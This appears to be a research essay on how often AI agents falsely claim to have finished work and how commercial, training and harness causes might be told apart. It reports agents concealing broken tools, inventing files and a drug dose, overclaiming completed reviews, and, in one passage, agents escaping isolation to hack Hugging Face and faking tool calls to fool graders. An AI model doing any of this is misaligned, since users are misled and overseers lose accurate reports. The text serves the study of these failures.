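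Confident language misled the judges, who rated a conversation as more complete when its closing message contained phrases like "has been processed", regardless of the outcome. They were also more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's score slightly, but only to 0.64.

A much simpler program, which learned the words and phrases that tend to accompany false success, did better, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. A company that reviewed the 10% of conversations the program rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. However, half of the program's warnings would be false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on the shop's, or vice versa.

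The judges included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three are well behind current models, so a company using a newer judge might get better results.

### Broken tools and missing files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, measured what agents do when they can't complete a task as instructed. They gave 11 models 200 sabotaged tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and law. The table shows the average results.

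| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answered without reporting the problem | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answered without reporting the problem | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was not | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| There was no download tool | Hid the failed download | 72.1% |
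| The file to download did not exist | Hid the failed download | 60.7% |

In the two download tasks, agents also invented the missing file and saved it under the requested name in 22% and 45% of cases. Guo and colleagues did not count an invented file if the file or the agent's reply gave any hint that it was a placeholder.

In one case, an agent searched for the dose of a blood-thinning drug, and its log recorded "Dose found: None". The agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. It already had the failed search result in its context, so missing information about the failure can't explain its answer.

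The rates behind these averages vary widely by model and obstacle. With the broken file reader, GPT-4.1 concealed the problem in 27.5% of tasks and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. GPT-5 concealed 72.5% of failed downloads when it had no download tool, but none when the file did not exist. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's training against deception explains GPT-5's better results on the download tasks, but the effect of that training evidently did not extend to every obstacle.

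The wording of the task also affected how often agents concealed failures. Many prompts required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to mention a broken tool. When the researchers removed that requirement, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5, and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. A good part of the original rate may therefore reflect agents following the format, though users who relied on the answers would be misled either way.

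Explicitly instructing the models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped. In single-file tasks, this cut concealment from 64% to 25% for the DeepSeek model, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5, and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2. The abstract calls these reductions "limited", which understates them, but even the best-performing model still concealed a failure in one task in four. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

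### Complaints from ordinary use

None of these experiments shows how often agents misreport ordinary work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, came closer by analysing 20,574 real coding sessions that developers had made public. A language model looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass discarded episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118.

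In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent misreported its own work. Some agents said a button or menu worked, but the developer replied that it still failed. Others claimed that uploads, tests or deployments had succeeded when they had not. In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a requirement when what the developer asked for was visibly missing.

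The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not sessions. It works out at about 3,640 episodes, and one session can contain several. At most 17.7% of sessions had a visible complaint of this kind, which would be the share if every episode came from a different session.

But the count includes only the false reports that developers noticed and mentioned in the conversation. It omits cases where the developer fixed the code without saying so or never discovered the problem. The data would not have included the 80-file review, for example, if the user had not looked closer.

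The count also includes honest mistakes, such as a button that worked when the agent tested it but failed on the developer's computer. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in about half of these episodes because the conversation showed only the failure.

Misreporting made up a larger share of the episodes in which developers objected to an agent's work in command-line tools such as Claude Code (26.7%) than in code editors such as Cursor (20.4%). But developers objected far more often in editors, with about 13 episodes per 100 messages compared with 5 at the command line. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 2.7 complaints about misreporting per 100 messages in editors and 1.4 at the command line. Developers using editors may watch the agent more closely and so catch more misreporting.

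Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes of all kinds became less frequent, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. This doesn't show that false reports became more common. The share could have grown because agents improved faster at writing code than at describing what they had done. The growth was also not statistically significant when editor and command-line sessions were analyzed separately, so some of it may come from the increasing number of command-line sessions in the data.

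The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, and Tang and colleagues expect that early adopters are overrepresented.

### What AI companies report

AI companies can see far more ordinary use than outside researchers can, and they publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write new replies in past ChatGPT conversations, then had another model label those replies. Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did in the same kind of simulation.

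Users can't work out from a relative improvement how often to expect a false report. OpenAI also used a lenient test of statistical significance and did not adjust for the number of behaviours it compared, so one or two apparent changes could be noise.

OpenAI's results for coding were less encouraging. In a simulation of OpenAI employees' work, Sol took more actions that a user would strongly object to than GPT-5.5 did, though such actions remained rare. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the common, less severe problems. In a more serious case at OpenAI, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged this, Sol found that its script had inserted the known answer. OpenAI's monitoring system, which had access to Sol's reasoning, concluded that Sol knew it had not done the calculation.

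In tests with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks, Sol's reasoning often mentioned that a tool was unavailable and sometimes included a plan to disclose this. But its final response could still present unverified work as finished.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported large improvements. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra on coding tasks chosen to provoke false statements about completed actions, checks or continuing background work. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. Both models ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI's products use to discourage such behaviour, so real users should see lower rates.

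OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged low-severity problems in 13.6% of Astra's attempts, compared with 19.5% of Sol's. These flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides false reports. They may also make Astra look better than it is, because the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. The coding test avoids most of this problem because it is based on the final response.

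Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of runs. These results needn't conflict, since a model can learn to describe its code accurately and still misreport which of 519 documents it opened.

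Improvement on one kind of honesty also doesn't guarantee improvement on others. Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed standing instructions to assert things it knew were false.

### When the transcript is wrong too

Most of these measurements rely on the transcript being accurate, but an incident in 2026 showed that agents can interfere with it. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet while they attempted ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Instead, they worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

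According to Smyth and colleagues' summary, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts. It also found that the agents expected the grader to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them.

This was an extreme case, in which agents were trying to cheat on very difficult problems, and there is no sign that agents reviewing files do anything similar. But a company that checks final reports only against transcripts would miss a fake entry that supported a false claim. It would be safer to use a record that the agent can't edit, kept by the computer that runs the tools.

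### Why the rates are so far apart

Part of the answer is arithmetic. The same false reports can produce a high or a low rate, depending on which cases the researcher divides them by:

| Study | False reports | As a share of failed or flagged cases | As a share of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 622 | 80.4% of incomplete reviews | 54.6% of runs |
| Advani, tau2-bench | 616 | 36% of failures | 6% of conversations |
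| Tang and colleagues | about 3,640 | 22.6% of episodes | at most 17.7% of sessions |

The higher figures help in judging whether to trust an agent that hasn't finished. The lower ones are closer to what someone needs to know before delegating a job. Someone who has already received a claim of success needs to know what share of such claims are false. Tau2-bench had 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones. If the agent claimed success every time it really succeeded, about 7% of its success claims were false.

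Task choice makes an even larger difference. Guo and colleagues sabotaged every task, so agents never had an ordinary success to report. Smyth and colleagues chose long reviews because short ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. OpenAI selected coding tasks that were likely to provoke dishonesty. These are sensible ways to study a problem or compare two models, but they don't measure how often agents misreport their work in ordinary use.

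The studies also define a false report differently. Suppose an agent opens 79 of the 80 files, fixes every bug and reports that it reviewed all 80. Smyth and colleagues would count this as an overclaim. A test like Advani's, which checks only the final state of the system, would count it as a success. Tang and colleagues would count it as a false report only if the developer noticed and complained.

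If the agent opens all 80 files and honestly reports a fix that turns out not to work, Smyth and colleagues would count no overclaim, but the other two methods could both count a false report. An agent could therefore rank well on one measure and badly on another for the same behaviour.

### Do easy or hard tasks produce more false reports?

The evidence on task difficulty seems to conflict. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the incentive to make false claims grows as tasks get harder or more tedious, because doing the work takes more effort while claiming to have done it still takes little. They point to METR's finding that agents cheat most on its hardest tasks. But in AppWorld, Advani found that false success made up a smaller share of failures as tasks got harder, falling from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 76.0% on the middle level and 70.1% on the hardest.

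Much of the conflict may arise because Advani's percentages are shares of failed tasks, not of all tasks, and agents usually fail more often on hard tasks. Suppose they fail 20% of the easiest tasks and 60% of the hardest. Applying Advani's percentages, about 18% of all easy tasks would end in false success, compared with 42% of all hard ones. False reports would then be more common on hard tasks, even though agents would accurately report a larger share of their failures on them.

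Agents may be less honest about failures on easy tasks because they stop before running into evidence that they were wrong. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made about 23 requests to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks the pattern reversed, with 51 requests before a false claim of success and 34 before an admission of failure. Carelessness might explain more of the false reports on easy tasks, and reluctance to admit failure might explain more of those on hard tasks, but request counts alone can't show this.

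The two sides also measure different things. METR's result concerns cheating, such as finding the answers in hidden files, which an agent can do without misreporting its work. "Difficult" is ambiguous too, since it can describe a proof that is hard to understand or a review of 519 short documents that is mostly long. Greater ability seems to help agents finish such a review more than it helps them describe it honestly. In the delegation experiment, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that the more capable models in either family were less likely to mislead once they had left files unread.

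A better test would change only one thing at a time. Researchers could ask the same agent to review 5, 50 and 500 similar files, then keep the number of files fixed and make the defects harder to find. They would need to report false claims both as a share of incomplete reviews and as a share of all reviews, since the two rates could easily move in opposite directions.

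## How to tell commercial causes from other failures

An agent opens 11 of 80 files and reports that it reviewed all 80. This may be because its maker trained it on ratings from pleased users, or because its harness deleted the list of files it still had to open. The user sees the same report either way, so to tell the explanations apart, an investigator has to work out what else each one predicts.

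A false report has a commercial cause when it would have been less likely if the company had earned its money differently. Profiting from the report doesn't prove this, since a bug can raise revenue even if the business model didn't cause it.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't do the task, or didn't notice that it had failed | False reports become rarer as models improve, and the agent repeats the claim when asked | The agent admits the gap as soon as someone asks |
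| The agent made up a detail | Some errors understate the work | Nearly all the errors overstate it |
| The harness lost or shortened the record of earlier steps | False reports become more common after a deletion or summary | The full record was in the conversation when the agent wrote its report |
| A tool wrongly returned success | The transcript supports the report, but the state of the system contradicts it | The transcript shows an error, or no tool call at all |
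| A grader had rewarded such reports | False reports are most common on work the grader couldn't check | Retraining with a grader that checks the work makes no difference |
| User approval had rewarded them | A version trained on ratings makes more false reports than one trained without them | The two versions make equally many |
| Someone chose the design or the claim for business reasons | The design changes when prices or costs change, and internal documents discuss the trade-off | The company kept the design even though it lost money |

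Several of these causes can contribute to one false report. The bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning came from a change meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session after more than an hour's break. Anthropic intended to clear the old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a coding error repeated the deletion on every later turn. If an agent in such a session had reported unfinished work as done, the immediate cause might have been a lost record, but the record was lost because of a coding error in a feature designed to save computing.

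### What one transcript can settle

For the 80-file report, an investigator could first look for a tool result that wrongly listed all 80 files as read. They could then check whether the harness deleted or summarised anything before the agent wrote its report, and whether the agent tried to open file 12 and got an error. If none of this happened, the agent had an accurate record when it stopped, so neither a faulty tool nor a lost record can explain the claim.

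The transcript can also show whether the agent had nearly filled its context window. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 tended to cut work short at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, although its window holds a million. A model could still have learned to stop early from training that penalized exceeding the limit.

It takes many transcripts to test whether an agent is making up details. An agent that fills gaps with guesses should sometimes guess too low, such as by reporting that it opened 60 files when it opened 80. If almost every error makes the work look more complete, random guessing is a poor explanation. But user ratings are not necessarily the cause, because people usually write reports after finishing a job, and a model that learned from those reports might assume that the job is finished.

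Grading, user ratings and business decisions are much harder to find in a transcript, because they influenced the agent before the run began. The agent's written reasoning sometimes gives a clue. Højmark and colleagues examined two versions of OpenAI's o3 on tests of whether a model tries to please its grader. They reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%. Searching the reasoning for mentions of a grader would therefore miss some cases.

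### Asking the agent

Claude models readily admitted unfinished work when Greenblatt asked about it, which is good evidence that they had the information for an honest report.

Greenblatt saw the same pattern with flaws in the work. In one project, agents built a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but the first version revealed one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately identified the flaw.

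In another project, he asked a model to combine several agents' attempts at a task and describe how they differed. One attempt had blatantly cheated, but the model didn't clearly flag this until he asked, and he wasted time having it merge that attempt with the others. The model may have a broader tendency not to report problems unless asked. It was describing other agents' work, so its failure to flag the cheating wasn't simply an attempt to make its own work look good.

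An admission shows that the model could identify the gap when asked, but not that it had done so while writing its report, because the question may have prompted it to reread the transcript. Greenblatt is unsure how available the information was to the model before he asked.

Asking an agent whether it finished a task can also lead it to say that it didn't. Greenblatt notes that models sometimes treat a request to look for issues as a hint that there is one. Once, a model kept asking him where the problem was when there was none. A fair test would ask the same question of agents that had finished everything. If they also said they hadn't, such admissions would be weak evidence of unfinished work.

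In its work on confessions, OpenAI counted cases where a model confessed to breaking instructions it had followed. But OpenAI had trained that model to confess, so its answers don't show how often a model without that training would admit to unfinished work.

What the agent gains from its answer may also matter. Greenblatt set up a harness that let an agent stop only after it wrote a sentence saying it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist. Agents sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. This looks like a lie told to stop the run, and it is hard to explain as ignorance if the same agent would admit the truth a moment later. But the agent may have treated the sentence as a password for ending the run rather than as a statement about the work.

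None of these answers reveals a commercial motive. When Greenblatt asked one agent about time constraints it had invented, it replied that it had been looking for an excuse to exit. He gave this explanation little more weight than another AI's reading of the transcript. Even if accurate, it wouldn't show how the model had acquired the habit. A penalty for long answers, a careless grader or impatient users could each have taught it to stop early.

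### Signs inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and researchers can search these for patterns that accompany a false report. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that uses some of these numbers to estimate the risk that an agent's final report overstates its work. They used three small open models: Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B-it.

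The models attempted tasks from Guo and colleagues' sabotaged set, which had broken tools and missing files, and similar tasks that worked normally. The final data had 940 false reports of completion, 839 honest reports of failure and 1,431 real successes.

Xu and colleagues measured how often the probe rated a randomly chosen false report as riskier than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.0. The probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on the model. The best AI judge, which read transcripts or final reports, scored 0.84. Even before the agent had written anything to the user, the probe's risk estimates were higher in runs that ended in false reports.

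It is tempting to conclude that the models knew they were going to mislead the user. But every false report came from a sabotaged task, while most of the faithful reports came from tasks that worked. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising that a task was in trouble. If it recognised every sabotaged task but couldn't tell false reports from honest admissions, its score on this mix would be

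(1,431 + 839 / 2) / 2,270 ≈ 0.82.

The actual scores are higher, so the probe probably detects something about the coming report as well. The clearest test would compare the 940 false reports only with the 839 honest admissions of failure.

The timing of the signal also makes it harder to interpret. For Qwen3-8B, the risk was high from early in the run. If it was high before the agent reached the obstacle, the probe can't have been detecting knowledge of a failure that hadn't happened yet. It may have been detecting the type of task or the instructions that came with it.

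Xu and colleagues also had the harness prompt the agent to check its claims against the evidence when the probe's risk estimate was high. Under neutral instructions, this cut the rate of false reports from 74% to 16% for Qwen3-8B and from 58% to 19% for Gemma. Without the probe, an instruction to report limitations honestly reduced the rates to 33% and 38%. These models could often write an honest report when told to, so a lack of ability can't fully explain the false reports.

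Researchers learn more about causes by changing a model's internal state and observing the effect. Højmark and colleagues describe such a test on Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that it had been using that representation to earn reward. The test did not concern false reports of finished work, but the same method could be used to study them.

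Even a perfect probe for false reports wouldn't reveal a motive, because the model contains no record of why the company chose its training method. A model trained on users' ratings and one trained by a careless grader could have the same internal signal. Xu and colleagues describe a mismatch between the report and the work, and decline to infer any intent to deceive.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the maker's product. If a cost-saving instruction in that product causes the model to overclaim, the overclaiming should stop when someone else runs the model.

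Smyth and colleagues also found overclaiming in the four open-weight models included in their file reviews. Among incomplete reviews, the share that misled the user was 65% for GLM-5.3, 67% for GLM-5.3-Flash, 82% for Qwen3.8-27B and 85% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All four rates fall within the range for proprietary models. Overclaiming therefore doesn't depend on a model running inside its maker's own subscription product.

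However, these runs weren't free of commercial influence. All four models ran inside Claude Code, so any effect of Anthropic's design choices would have remained. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, also served them for the test, and Alibaba served half of the Qwen runs.

The *MCAIR* experiments make it easier to separate commercial causes from other failures, because Xu and colleagues ran the models on their own graphics cards with a free, open-source harness. False reports were common even though nobody was billing a customer for those runs.

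But a downloaded model keeps the behavior it learned in training. If its maker had trained it to please users who couldn't check its work, it would still behave that way on a university's computer. The open-weight results therefore count against explanations that depend on billing, usage limits or hidden instructions in the maker's product. They provide almost no evidence about the role of user approval in training.

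They are also weak evidence against competition as a cause. Companies that release open-weight models compete for users, investors and good scores on public tests. A developer can also train a model on text written by a rival's model, and the new model could learn to write the same overconfident reports even if the developer collected no user ratings. Smyth and colleagues did not examine how the four models were trained. Similar rates across companies would also be expected if they all used graders that read only the final report.

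A more informative comparison would use a model from a laboratory that sells no products, trained on published data containing no text from commercial models. If it overclaimed as often as commercial models of similar ability, that would show that overclaiming can occur without commercial pressure. If it overclaimed less, the investigator would still have to rule out other differences in training before attributing the difference to commercial pressure.

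### What the Claude Code decline can show

Two of the three changes that Anthropic blamed for the decline of spring 2026 overlapped:

| Period in 2026 | Lower default effort | Bug deleting earlier reasoning | Limit on response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–7 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8–10 April | No | Yes | No |
| 11–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–20 April | No | No | Yes |

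Comparing February with late March would mix the effects of the lower default effort and the bug. The bug was active without the lower default for only about three days. The length limit arrived on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so comparing dates can't isolate the limit's effect. Anthropic said that the combination looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that its staff and tests couldn't reproduce the problems at first.

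The bug is still a good test of whether lost records cause false reports, because it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. If the rate of false reports rose from 5% to 12% in those sessions after 26 March, but from 5% to 6% in other sessions, the bug would account for about six of the seven percentage points. The figures from before that date are essential because people may leave a session idle when the job is long or difficult, and those jobs may produce more false reports anyway.

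Anthropic tested the length limit more directly. It removed lines from Claude Code's instructions to see what each one did, and found the 3% drop in performance. Researchers could measure honesty the same way, by giving an agent the same unfinished jobs with and without the 100-word limit and counting how many final reports failed to mention the unfinished work.

The episode is even less useful for identifying a motive. The lower effort setting benefited both Anthropic and its users, so the choice to introduce it doesn't show which benefit mattered more to the company. Its reversal after complaints doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a company trying to maximise profit would also reverse a saving that drove customers away.

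### Same model, different harness rules

Researchers can test a harness's effects fairly cheaply because they can change it without retraining the model. In the subagent experiment by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 left a file untouched in 28 in 100 reviews when subagents were prohibited, but in only 6 in 100 when they were required.

In the main experiment, agents could choose whether to use subagents, and Opus 5 never did. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report from July 2026 saying that Claude Code had added an instruction, for Opus 5 alone, not to use subagents unless the user asked. If the report is right, an instruction that most users never saw may have left many reviews less complete. The instruction would save computing, but a developer could also have added it because the model was delegating too much.

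Small changes in wording can also matter. In the main experiment, Opus 5 worked alone and left files untouched in 61 of 100 runs. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues prohibited subagents and told it to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself". It then left files untouched in 28 runs, and explicit false claims fell from 36 to 21. The instruction may not explain the whole difference, since the experiments were separate. Still, anyone comparing two products needs to give them the same instructions before attributing a difference to training or pricing.

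### Same model, different prices

A simple pricing experiment would charge some customers a subscription and others by the token, then compare how often the agent made false reports to each group. If both groups used the same model and harness on the same jobs, the rates should match, because the agent normally has no information about how the customer pays. A difference would suggest that the software or the jobs weren't the same.

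Pricing affects false reports through the company's decisions, which take time. A better study would follow a company for a year after it changed its prices for some customers but not others. Researchers would record every change to effort settings, stopping rules and instructions, and measure false reports on a fixed set of jobs. If the company shortened runs only for subscribers, and false reports then rose only in the subscription product, pricing would be the likely cause.

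Erlei and Meub's market game is a laboratory version of this comparison, because it had the same model sell under different rules. In single-round games, sellers with no stated objective tried to cheat in whatever way the rules allowed. When they had to charge for the treatment they gave, they gave cheap treatments to buyers with big problems. When they had to solve the problem, they overcharged. Telling them to care about fairness, or about the combined payoff of buyer and seller, nearly eliminated the cheating.

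The rules of that game determined how a seller could cheat, but whether it tried to depended on its objective. The sellers without an objective were not told to make money, but they were told to find a strategy for the game. They could also see the payoffs, which an agent reviewing files for a subscriber cannot.

Researchers could tell a coding agent how its maker earns money and see whether its reports change, but the agent might recognise the information as a test. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on invented documents, and the same method could work for pricing. One copy of a model would learn that its maker earns money whenever an agent claims success, and another that the maker earns money only after an independent check. If the first copy made more false reports, its beliefs about revenue would be affecting its behaviour. If the two copies behaved alike,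 revenue could still have influenced the maker's choice of graders and training data.

### Training with and without user approval

The most direct test of user approval would start with four copies of one model and train them on the same tasks for the same length of time. Two would have a grader that reads only the final report, and two a grader that also checks the transcript. One copy in each pair would also learn from user ratings. The rates of false reports below are invented:

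| | Without user ratings | With user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Grader reads only the report | 40% | 45% |
| Grader checks the transcript | 8% | 25% |

In this example, both causes matter. User ratings add only 5 percentage points when the grader rewards false reports, but 17 when the grader is good. In an experiment that used only the weaker grader, user approval would look almost harmless.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. The booking experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that user approval can be enough to cause overstatement, but it doesn't measure how much approval adds when a company also uses automated graders. Højmark and colleagues followed o3 through training with automated graders but did not train a matching copy on user ratings.

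Højmark and colleagues showed that researchers can tell whom a model is trying to please, at least in a simple case. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then gave each version short Python tasks with conflicting information about what two of these parties wanted in the code. Each version followed the preferences of the party it had learned to please.

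An earlier form of the test failed because it changed the model's beliefs about only one party. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. A study of false reports could have the same problem. A model that claims success to satisfy a grader may also believe that users want to hear it, so researchers would have to make the model believe that the grader and users want different things.

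Outsiders can't easily tell from a finished commercial model which influences led it to overstate what it has done. OpenAI says that the different rewards it combines in training can interact to encourage behaviour nobody wanted. Repeating the training run without user ratings would show their effect, but only the company has the data and computing power to do that.

### Internal documents

Experiments can show that a business decision increased false reports, but finding out why the decision was made usually takes documents or testimony. The strongest evidence of a commercial cause would be a test report showing that one version made more false claims and kept more customers, along with a record that the company released it for that reason. A record that the company delayed a launch to fix false reports would count against a commercial explanation for false reports in that release.

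Employees' accounts of the GPT-4o update are evidence of this kind, but they concern flattery. A comparable case about unfinished work would need evidence that someone had measured false completion claims, or at least knew about them. Anthropic's public account of the Claude Code decline gives the company's reasons for its changes, but it was written after the complaints and doesn't record the original discussions.

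Finding no incriminating documents would prove less than finding some. If a company never measured its product's false reports of completed tasks, its files can't show whether those reports helped sales, but customers could still have chosen the product because of the reports.
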